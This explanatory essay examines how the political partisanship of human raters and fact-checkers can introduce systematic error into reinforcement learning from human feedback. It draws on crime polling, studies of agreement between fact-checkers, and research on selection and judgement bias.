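# Evaluator partisanship as a source of systematic error in AI oversight

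## What is evaluator partisanship, and why would it matter for overseeing AI?

Evaluator partisanship is the part of a person's verdict on a factual claim that depends on which political side the claim helps or hurts. It matters for AI because companies that build language models such as ChatGPT pay people (called raters, annotators, evaluators or labelers) to judge the models' answers, then train the models towards the answers those people prefer. If the evaluators' politics bias their verdicts in a consistent direction, hiring more of them will not remove the bias, and the model may learn it.

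Much of what raters judge is not political. Partisanship becomes a problem when they judge contested claims, which are factual claims that have an answer in principle but on which political camps disagree. For example, the polling company Gallup asks Americans every autumn whether the country has more crime than it had a year ago. Gallup's *Smaller Majorities Say Crime In U.S. Is Serious, Increasing* reports that 90% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats said yes in October 2024. A year later, after Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president, Gallup's figures were 54% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats (The Washington Times, 2025). By November 2026 they were 35% and 45%, according to *Americans' Perceptions Of Crime Are Starting to Reflect Reality* (Asher, 2026).

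Crime fell throughout this period. FBI data show a 4.5% drop in 2024, according to Gallup's *Crime in U.S. Seen as Less Serious for Second Straight Year* (2025). The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) estimated that violent crime fell 9.3% and property crime fell 12.4% in 2025, and its preliminary figures for the first half of 2026 also show a decline. By the FBI's count, "more" was therefore the wrong answer in all three polls, but which party's members were more likely to give that answer changed.

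That reversal is better evidence of partisanship than the gap in any single year. Republicans and Democrats differ in where they live and what news they follow, and either difference could produce a gap without party loyalty. The faster fall in crime in 2025 might explain some of the Republicans' move towards the right answer, but it cannot explain why Democrats moved away from it. Asher adds that in all but five of the last 32 years surveyed, the president's party was less likely to say crime was rising. But control of the White House doesn't explain every change, since the share of Democrats who said crime was rising had already halved, from 58% to 29%, between 2023 and 2024, while Biden was president.

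Some of the wrong answers are random error, as when one respondent mishears the question and another has just had a car stolen. Asher points out that Gallup also leaves "crime" undefined, so one person may be thinking of murder and another of vehicle burglary. Mistakes that vary independently from person to person tend to cancel out as more answers are averaged. Systematic error points the same way across many judgments, so averaging doesn't reduce it. In October 2024, a majority of ten polled Republicans would very probably have given the wrong answer, and polling ten thousand would have made that result almost certain.

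Disagreement about values is a separate matter. The Marshall Project's *Are Americans Worried About Crime?* (2025) reports that in 2025 polling, around 80% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats favoured sending the National Guard into American cities to fight crime. No crime statistic could show that either side was incorrect, since people can accept the same figures and still differ over what the state should do. Other questions mix fact and value. In 2024, 78% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats told Gallup that crime was an extremely or very serious problem. That judgement depends on both how much crime a person thinks there is and how much they will tolerate.

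A wrong answer may also be insincere. John Roman, a researcher at NORC at the University of Chicago, told The Marshall Project that a growing number of people answer questions about crime to signal support for their party, even against their own experience. Researchers call it expressive responding when people give the answer that supports their side while believing or suspecting something else. A developer who trains a model on the answer gets the same label whether or not it was sincere. The remedy may differ, though, because paying people to be accurate could change an insincere answer and leave a sincere mistake uncorrected.

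The polls show only that a large party-linked error is possible on a question with a published answer. Gallup's respondents were not rating AI outputs. Raters are paid, follow instructions, and can perhaps use a search engine, and any of these might narrow the gap.

### How a rater's verdict reaches the model

The standard route is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model first learns to predict text from a vast body of human writing, so it is liable to reproduce anything in that writing, including falsehoods and abuse. RLHF then changes how the model behaves. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosophical study of the raters' role, divides the process into four steps, which the crime question can illustrate.

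1. Raters compare outputs. A user asks whether crime is rising, the model drafts one reply that amounts to "yes" and another that amounts to "no", and a rater marks the better one.
2. Where several raters have judged the same pair, the developer combines their labels, for instance by majority vote.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict from these labels which output raters would prefer. The reward model can then score any output, including answers to questions that no rater ever saw.
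4. The developer adjusts the language model so that it produces high-scoring outputs more often.

Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but they rely just as heavily on the raters.

The choice of raters can introduce party-linked errors before any comparisons are made. A pool recruited mostly from one party will carry that party's errors, and screening can tilt a mixed pool. Coyne reports that for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, OpenAI tended to reject candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. If a developer's staff share a political lean, such a test favours raters who share it too. In its early work on RLHF, Anthropic did not filter raters by agreement and hoped instead for the "wisdom of the crowd". That avoids importing the staff's lean, but combining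 many raters' judgments only reduces errors that differ from one rater to the next.

Instructions also matter, because a rater asked to pick the "better" answer may choose the truer one or the one they find more agreeable. Combining the labels can then hide disagreement among raters, because a majority vote gives a 60–40 split the same label as a unanimous vote. The reward model learns whatever features of an output predict the labels, including political slant if it is predictive. Training the AI with that reward model then spreads any such slant to new questions.

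The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, treats systematic error in training signals as a research priority. Its *Cognitive Science* agenda lists idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the sources of this error. The agenda does not name party loyalty, which may be harder to deal with than a truly idiosyncratic prior because half the raters may share it, while a prior held by one rater can average out in a large pool.

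AI systems increasingly produce work that people cannot reliably check unaided, such as long programs or expert arguments. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to help people judge such work, usually by reducing a hard judgment to an easier one. An AI critic might point out flaws for the rater to confirm, or, in debate, two AI systems might argue opposite answers before a human judge. These methods extend human judgment without replacing it. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement". This is a worry for contested claims, because the person making the final judgment may favor one side. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues raise a related concern about tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. They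 argue that training directly on human feedback is inadequate for such tasks because approval does not indicate correctness, and they doubt that debate and similar methods have a good way to combine correlated pieces of evidence. Verdicts from raters who belong to the same party are correlated in this way.

### What raters are for

Whether a partisan verdict counts as an error depends on what the developer wants from the rater. Coyne distinguishes three possibilities. Under *extension*, raters stand in for the system's designers, who lack the time to judge every output. A rater errs by departing from what the designers would have decided, and the designers can overrule any verdict they think wrong. Under *evidence*, verdicts are testimony about something independent of the designers, either a fact, such as whether a statement is true, or a community's standards, such as what its members find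 offensive. A rater errs by misjudging that fact or standard. Under *authority*, raters act as a "mini-legislature". Their verdicts bind the developer because the raters are a random or representative selection of the public to which the developer has agreed to defer. The raters can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer.

On a factual claim, therefore, "error" has a meaning under extension and under evidence but not under authority. A legislature can exceed its powers or owe its seats to a rigged selection, but these are faults of procedure. If a representative panel voted that crime had risen in 2025, the vote might give a developer a reason to change how a model answers the question, but it would not make the claim true. Coyne does allow for mixtures of evidence and authority, and borrows the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries, whose verdicts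 people have reason to accept both because juries track the truth and because their members are drawn at random.

The distinction changes the case for a balanced panel, a group of raters drawn in equal numbers from opposing political sides. Under authority, the argument for balance is legitimacy, since people affected by a system should have a say in what it does, whether or not that makes it more accurate. Even then, equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats are an odd way to represent a country where, according to The Marshall Project, as many as 43% of people call themselves independents. Under extension, Coyne regards the demand for a representative pool as misplaced, because the aim is to reproduce the designers' judgment, including its political lean.

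If a panel's judgments are treated as evidence, partisan balance is useful only if it improves accuracy, which requires the two sides' errors to offset each other. They did not in October 2024, when 59.5% of a panel split evenly between Gallup's Republicans and Democrats would have wrongly said that crime was up. In November 2026, the figure for an equally balanced panel would have been 40%, because the size of the errors had changed.

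Coyne advises choosing the account according to the question, and collecting separate ratings for separate questions. Whether a model has given the right dose of a medicine is a matter for evidence. Whether it should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer is, in Coyne's scheme, a matter for authority, even though the election has a factual answer. A contested claim raises two questions, whether it is true and whether the model should assert it. A rater who only marks the better reply answers both at once, so the developer cannot tell whether the rater thought the claim false or thought it unwise to say. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, similarly lists biased judgment and contested values as separate bottlenecks in human supervision. Evaluator partisanship, in the sense of an error, concerns whether a claim is true.

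### Agreement and accuracy

People judging the same fact should tend to agree, so researchers often start by measuring how much raters agree. Coyne notes that such measures suit questions of extension and factual evidence, but not cases where raters are supposed to represent a divided public. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of claims on which two raters give the same verdict. It overstates agreement when raters use one verdict most of the time, since their verdicts will often match by chance.

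Kappa corrects for the luck. It takes the agreement observed, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides the result by the largest value it could have had:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two fact-checkers agree on 80 of 100 claims, and each rates 80 of the claims "false" and 20 "true". If their verdicts were unrelated, both would say "false" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the claims and "true" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. If each had rated only half the claims "false", chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same 80 matches would have given a kappa of 0.60. Kappa is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mix of verdicts. Variants such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's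 alpha extend the idea to larger groups of raters.

When raters score claims on a scale, such as 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true), researchers usually report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the correlation, so a panel that rates every claim exactly one point too high still correlates perfectly with the correct scores. If every claim in a test favours the same party, a partisan panel could shift all its scores by the same amount, and the correlation wouldn't reveal the bias.

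The area under the curve, or AUC, measures how well a set of scores separates true claims from false ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the AUC either. Unlike kappa or a correlation between two raters, AUC requires an answer key that marks each claim as true or false.

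People write the answer key for contested claims. Shi and colleagues, who built a large set of tests for human and AI judges, included only datasets whose labels were at least 90% accurate and backed by experts or curated answer keys, a standard that would be hard to meet for many political claims. Crime is easier to check because government agencies count it, but for 2023 the FBI's statistics showed a decrease while those of the Bureau of Justice Statistics showed no change. Gallup also reports that Americans, especially Republicans, rate both the FBI and the Justice Department poorly. Many political claims have no official count, so the answer key is a fact-checker's verdict, and "accuracy" means agreement with that fact-checker.

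Agreement between raters only loosely constrains their accuracy. Suppose the two fact-checkers match on 80 of 100 claims, each of which is either true or false. On each of the 20 claims where they differ, exactly one of them is right. On the other 80, they may both be right or both be wrong, so their average accuracy could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. We therefore can't treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy without knowing why they agree.

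The 2024 poll shows that agreement can be misleading. Two randomly chosen Republicans would have agreed about 82% of the time on whether crime was up, compared with about 59% for two Democrats. Yet the Republicans were wrong far more often, by the FBI's count. Agreement between a Republican and a Democrat would have been better evidence that their answer was right, because a shared party could not explain it, though both might still have relied on the same mistaken source.

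## How often do professional fact-checkers agree?

Where no official count exists, researchers score raters against a fact-checker's verdict. If a second fact-checker would have reached a different verdict, some of what looks like rater error only reflects the choice of fact-checker. Studies of the main American fact-checking organisations find that when two of them check the same claim, they give it the same rating about two-thirds of the time. They rarely contradict each other outright, with one rating a claim true and the other false. Researchers disagree mainly about how to count the cases in between, and it is unclear whether the few claims that more than one organisation checks resemble the rest.

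Most of the difficulty in comparing fact-checkers comes from their graded ratings. PolitiFact uses six: True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire, which means false and ridiculous. The Washington Post's Fact Checker column gives a true claim a "Geppetto Checkmark" and a misleading one one to four Pinocchios. Snopes has a five-point scale from True to False and extra labels such as Miscaptioned, Scam and Satire. Anyone comparing these organisations has to decide which statements count as the same claim, which ratings are equivalent, and how far apart two ratings must be to count as a disagreement.

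### Same verdicts, different agreement rates

Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker on statements by candidates in the 2016 US presidential election. Lim gathered 1,178 fact-checks from PolitiFact and 325 from the Fact Checker. Two raters used the articles' titles to judge whether statements were the same, similar or different, and found 77 that both organisations had checked. Lim merged PolitiFact's False and Pants on Fire ratings so that both scales had five levels. The organisations gave identical ratings to 49 statements and close ratings to 22, and disagreed on the other 6.

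The agreement rate in Lim's data is 49 out of 77 (64%) if only identical ratings count, and 71 out of 77 (92%) if close ratings count too. The looser rule also makes chance agreement more likely. Two organisations picking at random from five equally common ratings would match exactly 20% of the time, but would land on the same or a neighbouring rating 52% of the time. If "close" means neighbouring, correcting for chance with the kappa formula gives 0.55 for exact agreement and 0.84 for the looser rule. Real ratings are not equally common, so these values are only illustrative, but they suggest that the 92% isn't just due to chance.

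A 2017 draft of Lim's study merged the ratings differently and led to headlines about fact-checkers who couldn't agree on what was true. According to the journalism institute Poynter (2017), the draft split each scale in two. It put True, Mostly True and Half True in one group, along with the Geppetto Checkmark, One Pinocchio and Two Pinocchios, and put all other ratings in the other group. On 14 of 70 statements (20%), the two organisations' ratings fell into different groups, and Lim described these ratings as "completely opposite". But neither organisation gave a fully true rating to any statement that the other had rated false or mostly false. At least seven of the 14 disagreements were between adjacent ratings: four paired Mostly False with Two Pinocchios, and three paired Half True with Three Pinocchios.

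The organisations' own editors disputed how their rating scales had been matched. Angie Holan of PolitiFact told Poynter that Two Pinocchios could be equivalent to either Half True or Mostly False, and Glenn Kessler of the Post described a "fuzzy line" between two Pinocchios and three. If they are right, some of the differences in the middle of the scale, though probably not all, come from the conversion rather than the fact-checkers. In the published version, Lim still found that the organisations agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths but much less often on statements in the Half True and Mostly False range, and partly blamed politicians who choose ambiguous words.

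The relevant figure for training an AI model depends on the kind of label. If a developer trains a model to predict a claim's position on the scale, a one-step difference is a small error, and 92% is the better guide. If the label is true or false, a one-step difference does no harm near the ends of the scale but can flip the label in the middle. The better guide is then how often both organisations put a claim on the same side of the dividing line, which was about 80% of the time in Lim's draft. About a fifth of the labels would therefore depend on which organisation the developer used. The developer could discard claims with middling ratings, but would lose many of the ambiguous political statements that raters are also likely to find hard.

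In the kind of comparison used in RLHF, a fact-checker who rates everything one step more harshly would still prefer the same reply out of two, because only the order matters. But harshness that varies from claim to claim can reverse the order.

### When does a difference count as a disagreement?

Michelle Amazeen, a communication scholar, had earlier found far more consistency than Lim did. Her work, including *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015), drew on fact-checks of political advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 US elections. According to Poynter, Amazeen treated all degrees of inaccuracy as the same because One Pinocchio on one organisation's scale did not consistently correspond to Mostly True on another's. This avoids disputes over how to convert ratings between scales, but it counts a Half True from one organisation and a Pants on Fire from another as agreement.

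Fact-checkers can also easily agree by chance on whether something is wrong with a claim, because they mostly choose claims that look doubtful. *Fact-check?* (2026) reports that 39 organisations rated only 8% of the claims they checked as true. Two organisations that each rated a random 8% of claims as true would agree 85% of the time on whether a claim was true.

Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, compared Snopes with PolitiFact across every topic they covered between January 2016 and August 2022. They used software to match claims that shared enough distinctive vocabulary, and set the threshold by testing the software on Lim's hand-labelled statements. Of 11,639 Snopes claims, 749 had a match at PolitiFact. The two organisations gave the same rating to 521 of these (69.6%) and different ratings to 228 (30.4%). *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues,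 2025), a later paper on a fact-checking dataset, gives the 228 as 6.5%, but that is roughly the share of Snopes claims that had a match.

Merging True with Mostly True and False with Mostly False only slightly reduced the number of pairs with different ratings, from 228 to 193, or 25.8% of all pairs. Lee and colleagues then read all 228 to find out why the ratings differed.

- In 98 pairs, the difference came from Snopes' more fine-grained ratings, which include labels that PolitiFact doesn't use.
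- In 59, the organisations focused on different parts of the claim. Both found that members of Congress had not voted themselves a 21% pay raise in 2022. Snopes rated the claim False, but PolitiFact chose Mostly False because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up.
- In 57, the claims were not the same. One of these pairs matched a claim that five people died in the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021 with a claim that only one did.
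- In 13, Snopes had rated a claim Unproven and PolitiFact had rated it False, a difference the researchers put down to timing.
- One was a contradiction. The politician Ben Carson had written that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should lose their citizenship. Snopes took this to mean illegal immigrants and PolitiFact took it to include any American, so they disagreed about whether Carson had said it of illegal immigrants.

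One contradiction in 749 pairs is good evidence that the two organisations seldom reach opposite conclusions about the same facts, but it is poor evidence of label quality. Lee and colleagues could read both articles to see why the ratings differed, but a model trained on the ratings alone would not have that information. Many of the pairs that differed in focus or timing would still give it conflicting labels.

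The 521 agreements may also include mismatched claims. When Lee and colleagues tested the software on Lim's statements, a quarter of the matches it reported were wrong. At that rate, about 187 of the 749 pairs would be mismatched. The researchers read only the pairs with different ratings and found 57 mismatches, so another 130 or so may be among the agreements. Removing only the 57 known mismatches would raise exact agreement to 75%. Removing all 187 would return it to 70%, because the mismatched pairs would have received the same rating about as often as the genuine matches. That is plausible when so many ratings are False.

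Brazilian data with a similar raw agreement rate led to the opposite conclusion. Lelo (2023), in *Assessing the consistency of fact-checking in political debates*, studied how five organisations judged claims from Brazil's 2022 presidential debates. Altuncu and colleagues report that the verdicts agreed in 97 of 142 overlapping fact-checks, or 68%, close to the 70% for Snopes and PolitiFact. Lelo nevertheless described a widespread lack of consistency, and attributed it to conflicting methods and different interpretations of the candidates' words. Lee and colleagues had treated differences of focus as a reason not to count verdicts as disagreeing, but Lelo treated them as real disagreement. A developer has more reason to side with Lelo, because raters also have to decide how to interpret a claim.

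Fact-checkers can accept the same evidence and still give different ratings. *In live presidential debate coverage, fact-checkers draw similar conclusions* (Tucker, 2016) describes how student researchers at Duke University compared seven news outlets' fact-checks of the second debate between Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. The outlets disagreed about three of the 24 claims that more than one of them had checked. One was Trump's statement that Bill Clinton "was impeached", lost his law licence and paid an $850,000 fine to Paula Jones. Politico called Trump wrong because the payment was a settlement, not a fine. The New York Times rated the statement mostly accurate because Clinton had been impeached and had lost his licence for a time, and it mentioned the settlement only near the end.

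The other example concerned Trump's claim that Hillary Clinton deleted 33,000 emails after receiving a subpoena. Politico called it misleading because Clinton had ordered the deletion before the subpoena arrived. The Times left out that detail and called the claim mostly true, while PolitiFact rated it Half True. A developer who needed a single true-or-false label could defend either label.

### Agreement on the degree of falsehood

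Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, treated whether a statement is false and how false it is as separate questions. They took 513 statements that Trump had made as president and that PolitiFact had rated Half True or worse, and looked for them in the Washington Post's database of 30,573 false or misleading Trump claims. Two coders counted entries as a match if they shared a phrase of about two to five words, covered the same topic and were dated within three days of each other, though the coders relaxed the wording rule in a few cases. They found 77% of the statements in the Post's database.

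The two organisations' ratings had a correlation of 0.45 on the 109 statements that both had rated. They agreed almost perfectly on Pants on Fire statements, but Half True statements received a seemingly random spread of Pinocchios. Most differences were a single category, and only six were as large as two. The correlation would probably have been higher if the sample had included true statements, because a narrow range of ratings tends to weaken a correlation. Still, a correlation of 0.45 makes the ratings a weak guide to which of two misleading statements is worse.

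Markowitz and colleagues also report nearly complete agreement on the basic verdict, but their main sample made this almost inevitable. The Post's database contained only false or misleading statements, so any statement that the coders found there counted as at least misleading. A better test used 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated True or Mostly True, and only one of them appeared in the Post's database. The Post had tried to record all of Trump's false claims, so the absence of the other 63 suggests that its staff did not consider them false. However, the staff may have overlooked some, or worded them differently enough that the researchers' search for exact matches missed them.

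The researchers took a random sample of 100 PolitiFact fact-checks and looked for the same statements on FactCheck.org and Snopes. FactCheck.org had checked 21 of them and Snopes had checked 8 of those 21, and the sites never disagreed about whether a statement was true. This is reassuring, but the sample is small. Even if FactCheck.org disagreed with PolitiFact 13% of the time, about 1 in 20 samples of 21 statements would contain no disagreements.

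Finally, all four researchers checked ten statements themselves without consulting published fact-checks. They were unanimous on eight. They all thought the other two were probably false, but they applied different standards of proof. Three researchers rated them false, while the fourth found the evidence too ambiguous to do so.

### Few claims get a second check

All these figures describe claims that at least two organisations chose to check, and such claims are uncommon. Lim put the overlap at one statement in ten. Altuncu and colleagues collected 118,112 fact-checked claims from 39 organisations and found that more than one organisation had checked 2,977 of the 113,762 distinct claims, or 2.6%. Their strict matching threshold probably missed some overlap, but they also cite a multilingual dataset in which only about 10% of claims had more than one fact-check. Markowitz and colleagues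 found a 77% overlap, an exception that reflects the Post's attempt to record every false claim by one man.

Fact-checkers often disagree about what is worth checking. *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models* (2020) describes a dataset of 880 sentences from US presidential debates that records which ones each of nine fact-checking sources chose. Only one sentence was chosen by all nine sources, and 12 were chosen by seven. These choices affect agreement rates whether or not they favour a party.

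Two organisations may be most likely to check the same claim when it is clearly false, because clear falsehoods stand out and make for a decisive article. FactCheck.org, for instance, usually stops working on a claim once it appears to be true. If clear falsehoods are overrepresented among the claims that both organisations check, published agreement rates are too high for claims in general. Suppose that fact-checkers agree on 95% of clear claims and 60% of ambiguous ones. They would agree on 88% of claims in a sample where four-fifths were clear, but only about 78% if half were clear.

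The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Markowitz and colleagues found about 80% of PolitiFact's Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire statements in the Post's database, but only 65% of its Half True ones. That is the expected pattern, but the Post's staff may have considered some of the missing Half True statements and decided they weren't misleading enough to include. Those cases would be disagreements about the verdict that look like differences in selection. In the smaller sample, FactCheck.org had checked 3 of the 16 statements (19%) that PolitiFact rated True or Mostly True and 17 of the 77 (22%) that it rated Mostly False or worse. This difference is too small to support any conclusion.

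Second checks may also become rarer. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. In 2025, more than 30 projects stopped publishing and only 10 started.

### Experts who don't choose their claims

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by giving several experts the same claims. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) did this with three professional fact-checkers. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for chatbots' answers to questions about politics and current events, used the same approach on the kind of material that AI raters see. An AI model splits each answer into separate claims, and specialists with fact-checking experience look for evidence and mark each claim true or false. The instructions reserve "false" for claims that the evidence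 clearly contradicts, so an ambiguous claim counts as true.

At least two experts independently judged each of about 300 claims in the final test. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read much like kappa, was 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.51). On a separate set of about 200 claims used to develop the method, it was 0.47. Both values indicate much less agreement than the phrase "expert-verified" might suggest.

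These experts may have agreed as often as fact-checking organisations do, even though their alpha was 0.39. Wilde and colleagues designed the test so that 20% of its claims were unsupported. If each expert marked a fifth of the claims false, an alpha of 0.39 would correspond to agreement on about 80% of claims, which is roughly the rate in Lim's draft when each scale was divided only into two halves. The percentages for fact-checking organisations might look equally modest after a correction for chance, since their verdicts are often skewed even more towards one answer.

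The same project found much higher agreement on other questions, with an alpha of 0.83 for what type of source an answer cited and 0.72 for whether an answer was politically neutral. The experts agreed more about neutrality than about truth, but they had a detailed flowchart for judging neutrality, whereas two experts checking the same factual claim could find different evidence. Clearer instructions can raise agreement, as when Wilde and colleagues refined their guidelines on source types and alpha rose from 0.74 to 0.82.

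Based on the experts' recorded reasoning, Wilde and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to how strictly experts applied the standard, not to different views of the facts. For example, one claim held that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two experts could find the same government statements and still disagree about whether they amounted to "most states". The researchers don't report what percentage of disagreements were of this kind.

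Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of these cases, the AI judge was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. One claim said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some were still in place. The 60% figure includes cases in which the experts were simply wrong, so it doesn't measure how often experts disagree because of ambiguity. It does mean many of the experts' original "true" verdicts were open to challenge.

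An expert who demands strong evidence for every claim will mark more claims false, whichever side the claims help, so differences in strictness aren't partisan in themselves. But a rater can also be strict with the other party's claims and lenient with their own party's, and defend each verdict as a reasonable reading of the instructions. This is easiest to do with claims in the middle of the scale.

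### Why fact-checkers might agree

Fact-checkers read one another's work, so their verdicts are not always independent. In April 2021, Snopes examined a claim that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack and rated it Unproven. Three days later, PolitiFact rated the claim False, citing Snopes's article. The ratings differed, but when a second organisation repeats an earlier verdict, its agreement may add little new evidence.

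The political scientist Joseph Uscinski objected more broadly to Amazeen's use of agreement as evidence of accuracy. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)* (2015), he argued that fact-checkers' political biases could explain their agreement as easily as their common access to the truth. Agreement rates alone can't show which explanation is right. Uscinski also objected that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and claims about the future or about disputed causes. Some evidence supports that distinction. Lee and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Marietta, Barker and Bowser in which three fact-checking organisations agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt.

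## Do fact-checkers favour a political party?

American fact-checkers rate Republicans' statements more harshly than Democrats'. This gap could reflect the fact-checkers' choices, the politicians' honesty, or both. Two political scientists counted PolitiFact's ratings and found similar gaps but drew opposite conclusions, as the journalism scholar Lucas Graves recounts in the Columbia Journalism Review. In 2009, John Sides tallied a few dozen ratings of claims about healthcare reform. Republicans' statements got the two worst ratings almost three times as often as Democrats', and Sides concluded that the reform's opponents had been more dishonest than its supporters. In 2011, Eric Ostermeier also found a three-to-one gap, but suggested that PolitiFact was singling out Republicans.

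Over 13 months, PolitiFact checked 191 statements by Republican officeholders and 179 by Democratic ones, according to Ostermeier's count (Smart Politics, 2011). It rated 39% of the Republicans' statements False or Pants on Fire, compared with 12% of the Democrats'. Poynter reported a similar gap, 32% to 11%, in a later count of 100 fact-checks. But among commentators and campaign groups in Ostermeier's count, PolitiFact gave its two worst ratings to 29% of conservatives' statements and 31% of liberals'. If PolitiFact were generally hostile to the right, it should have rated conservatives worse in this group too, although the group contained only 85 statements.

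### Three ways to get the same numbers

Suppose that politicians from Party A and Party B each make 1,000 checkable statements. A fact-checker checks 100 from each party and rates 40 of Party A's and 20 of Party B's as false. At least three situations would produce these verdicts.

| Explanation | False among all 1,000 | False among the 100 checked | Rated false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real difference | A 400, B 200 | A 40, B 20 | A 40, B 20 |
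| Biased selection | A 200, B 200 | A 40, B 20 | A 40, B 20 |
| Biased judgement | A 200, B 200 | A 20, B 20 | A 40, B 20 |

A fact-checker could rate party A's statements false twice as often as party B's for any of three reasons. The difference may be real, so that a fact-checker who picks statements at random and judges them correctly finds that A's politicians say false things twice as often. With biased selection, the parties are equally truthful, but the fact-checker looks for A's falsehoods. With biased judgement, the fact-checker picks statements at random but wrongly rates 20 of A's 80 true statements false.

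A second fact-checker could expose the biased judgement by rechecking the 200 statements, provided they didn't share the bias. Rechecking would not distinguish biased selection from a real difference between the parties, because every verdict is correct in both cases. Distinguishing them would require a representative sample of everything the politicians said.

Of the three cases, only biased judgement puts wrong labels into a dataset. But in all three, a model trained on the verdicts could learn that Party A's statements are more likely to be false and apply that pattern to statements nobody has checked.

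### How fact-checkers frame and judge claims

Uscinski's dispute with Amazeen over whether agreement between fact-checkers is evidence of accuracy began with a broader attack on fact-checking. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) objected that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as a single fact, and rate predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the events have happened. They argued that both practices assume facts are unambiguous, which leaves no room for genuine political debate about them.

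Neither practice favours a party in itself, but both allow a fact-checker to favour one. Politico and The New York Times, for example, disagreed about Trump's statement on Bill Clinton's impeachment because they weighed its parts differently. A fact-checker who stressed the false parts of Republicans' statements and the true parts of Democrats' could defend each verdict separately. To show that this happens, critics would need to compare how fact-checkers treat many such statements from both parties, because examples of poor method aren't enough.

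In her reply, *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, Amazeen argued that Uscinski and Butler were themselves guilty of biased selection, because they took examples from several organisations that did not check facts regularly or consistently and then generalised to fact-checking as a whole. She also objected that they had no figures to support some of their criticisms, and offered her own evidence of consistency. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* puts agreement at 95% to 100% for claims in advertisements from 2008 and 2012. Amazeen argued that fact-checking has an important role as long as unambiguous deception continues.

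High agreement among fact-checkers is a good defence of checking blatant falsehoods. It is a weaker defence of checking ambiguous claims, where fact-checkers disagree most and a partisan would have the most freedom. It also doesn't answer Uscinski's later objection that a shared bias could produce the agreement.

Bias could also enter through a fact-checker's choice of question. Marietta, Barker and Bowser, in *Fact-Checking Polarized Politics* (2015), found that the three major American fact-checking sites differed substantially in both the questions they asked and the answers they gave about climate change, racism and the national debt. They concluded that this limited the sites' usefulness to citizens deciding which version of a disputed reality to believe. For instance, one site might check whether the debt has grown, while another checks whether debt of that size harms the economy. Both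 could answer correctly and still leave their readers with opposite impressions.

Rechecking the verdicts would not reveal bias in the choice of questions, because each verdict is right for the question asked. The study doesn't establish that any site's questions favoured a party, but it suggests a problem for AI developers. A rater who compares two replies to a broad question about the debt must also decide which facts matter, and two accurate replies can help different sides.

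### Which claims do they choose?

PolitiFact's founding editor, Bill Adair, said in 2009 that the staff check things they are curious about and statements they think are wrong. PolitiFact has never claimed to choose statements at random. Its selection method could produce a partisan gap in the ratings if the staff are quicker to suspect one party. Ostermeier accepted that one party might make more false claims, but noted that PolitiFact had offered no evidence that its ratings reflected such a difference.

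Graves, who watched fact-checkers at work for his doctoral research, thought their ratings were a poor measure of a party's overall truthfulness but a reasonable way to detect flagrant falsehoods, because fact-checkers skip obviously true statements, try to avoid opinions, and prefer claims that seem important or outlandish. He cited Michele Bachmann, a Republican congresswoman, who got PolitiFact's two worst ratings on 60% of 59 statements. Graves argued that anyone who believes fact-checkers overlook equally outrageous claims by Democrats should make that case on its merits. In response to Ostermeier, MinnPost (2011) proposed much the same test, which was to show that PolitiFact fixates on Republican claims while ignoring similar Democratic ones. But the decision about which claims are similar can also be partisan.

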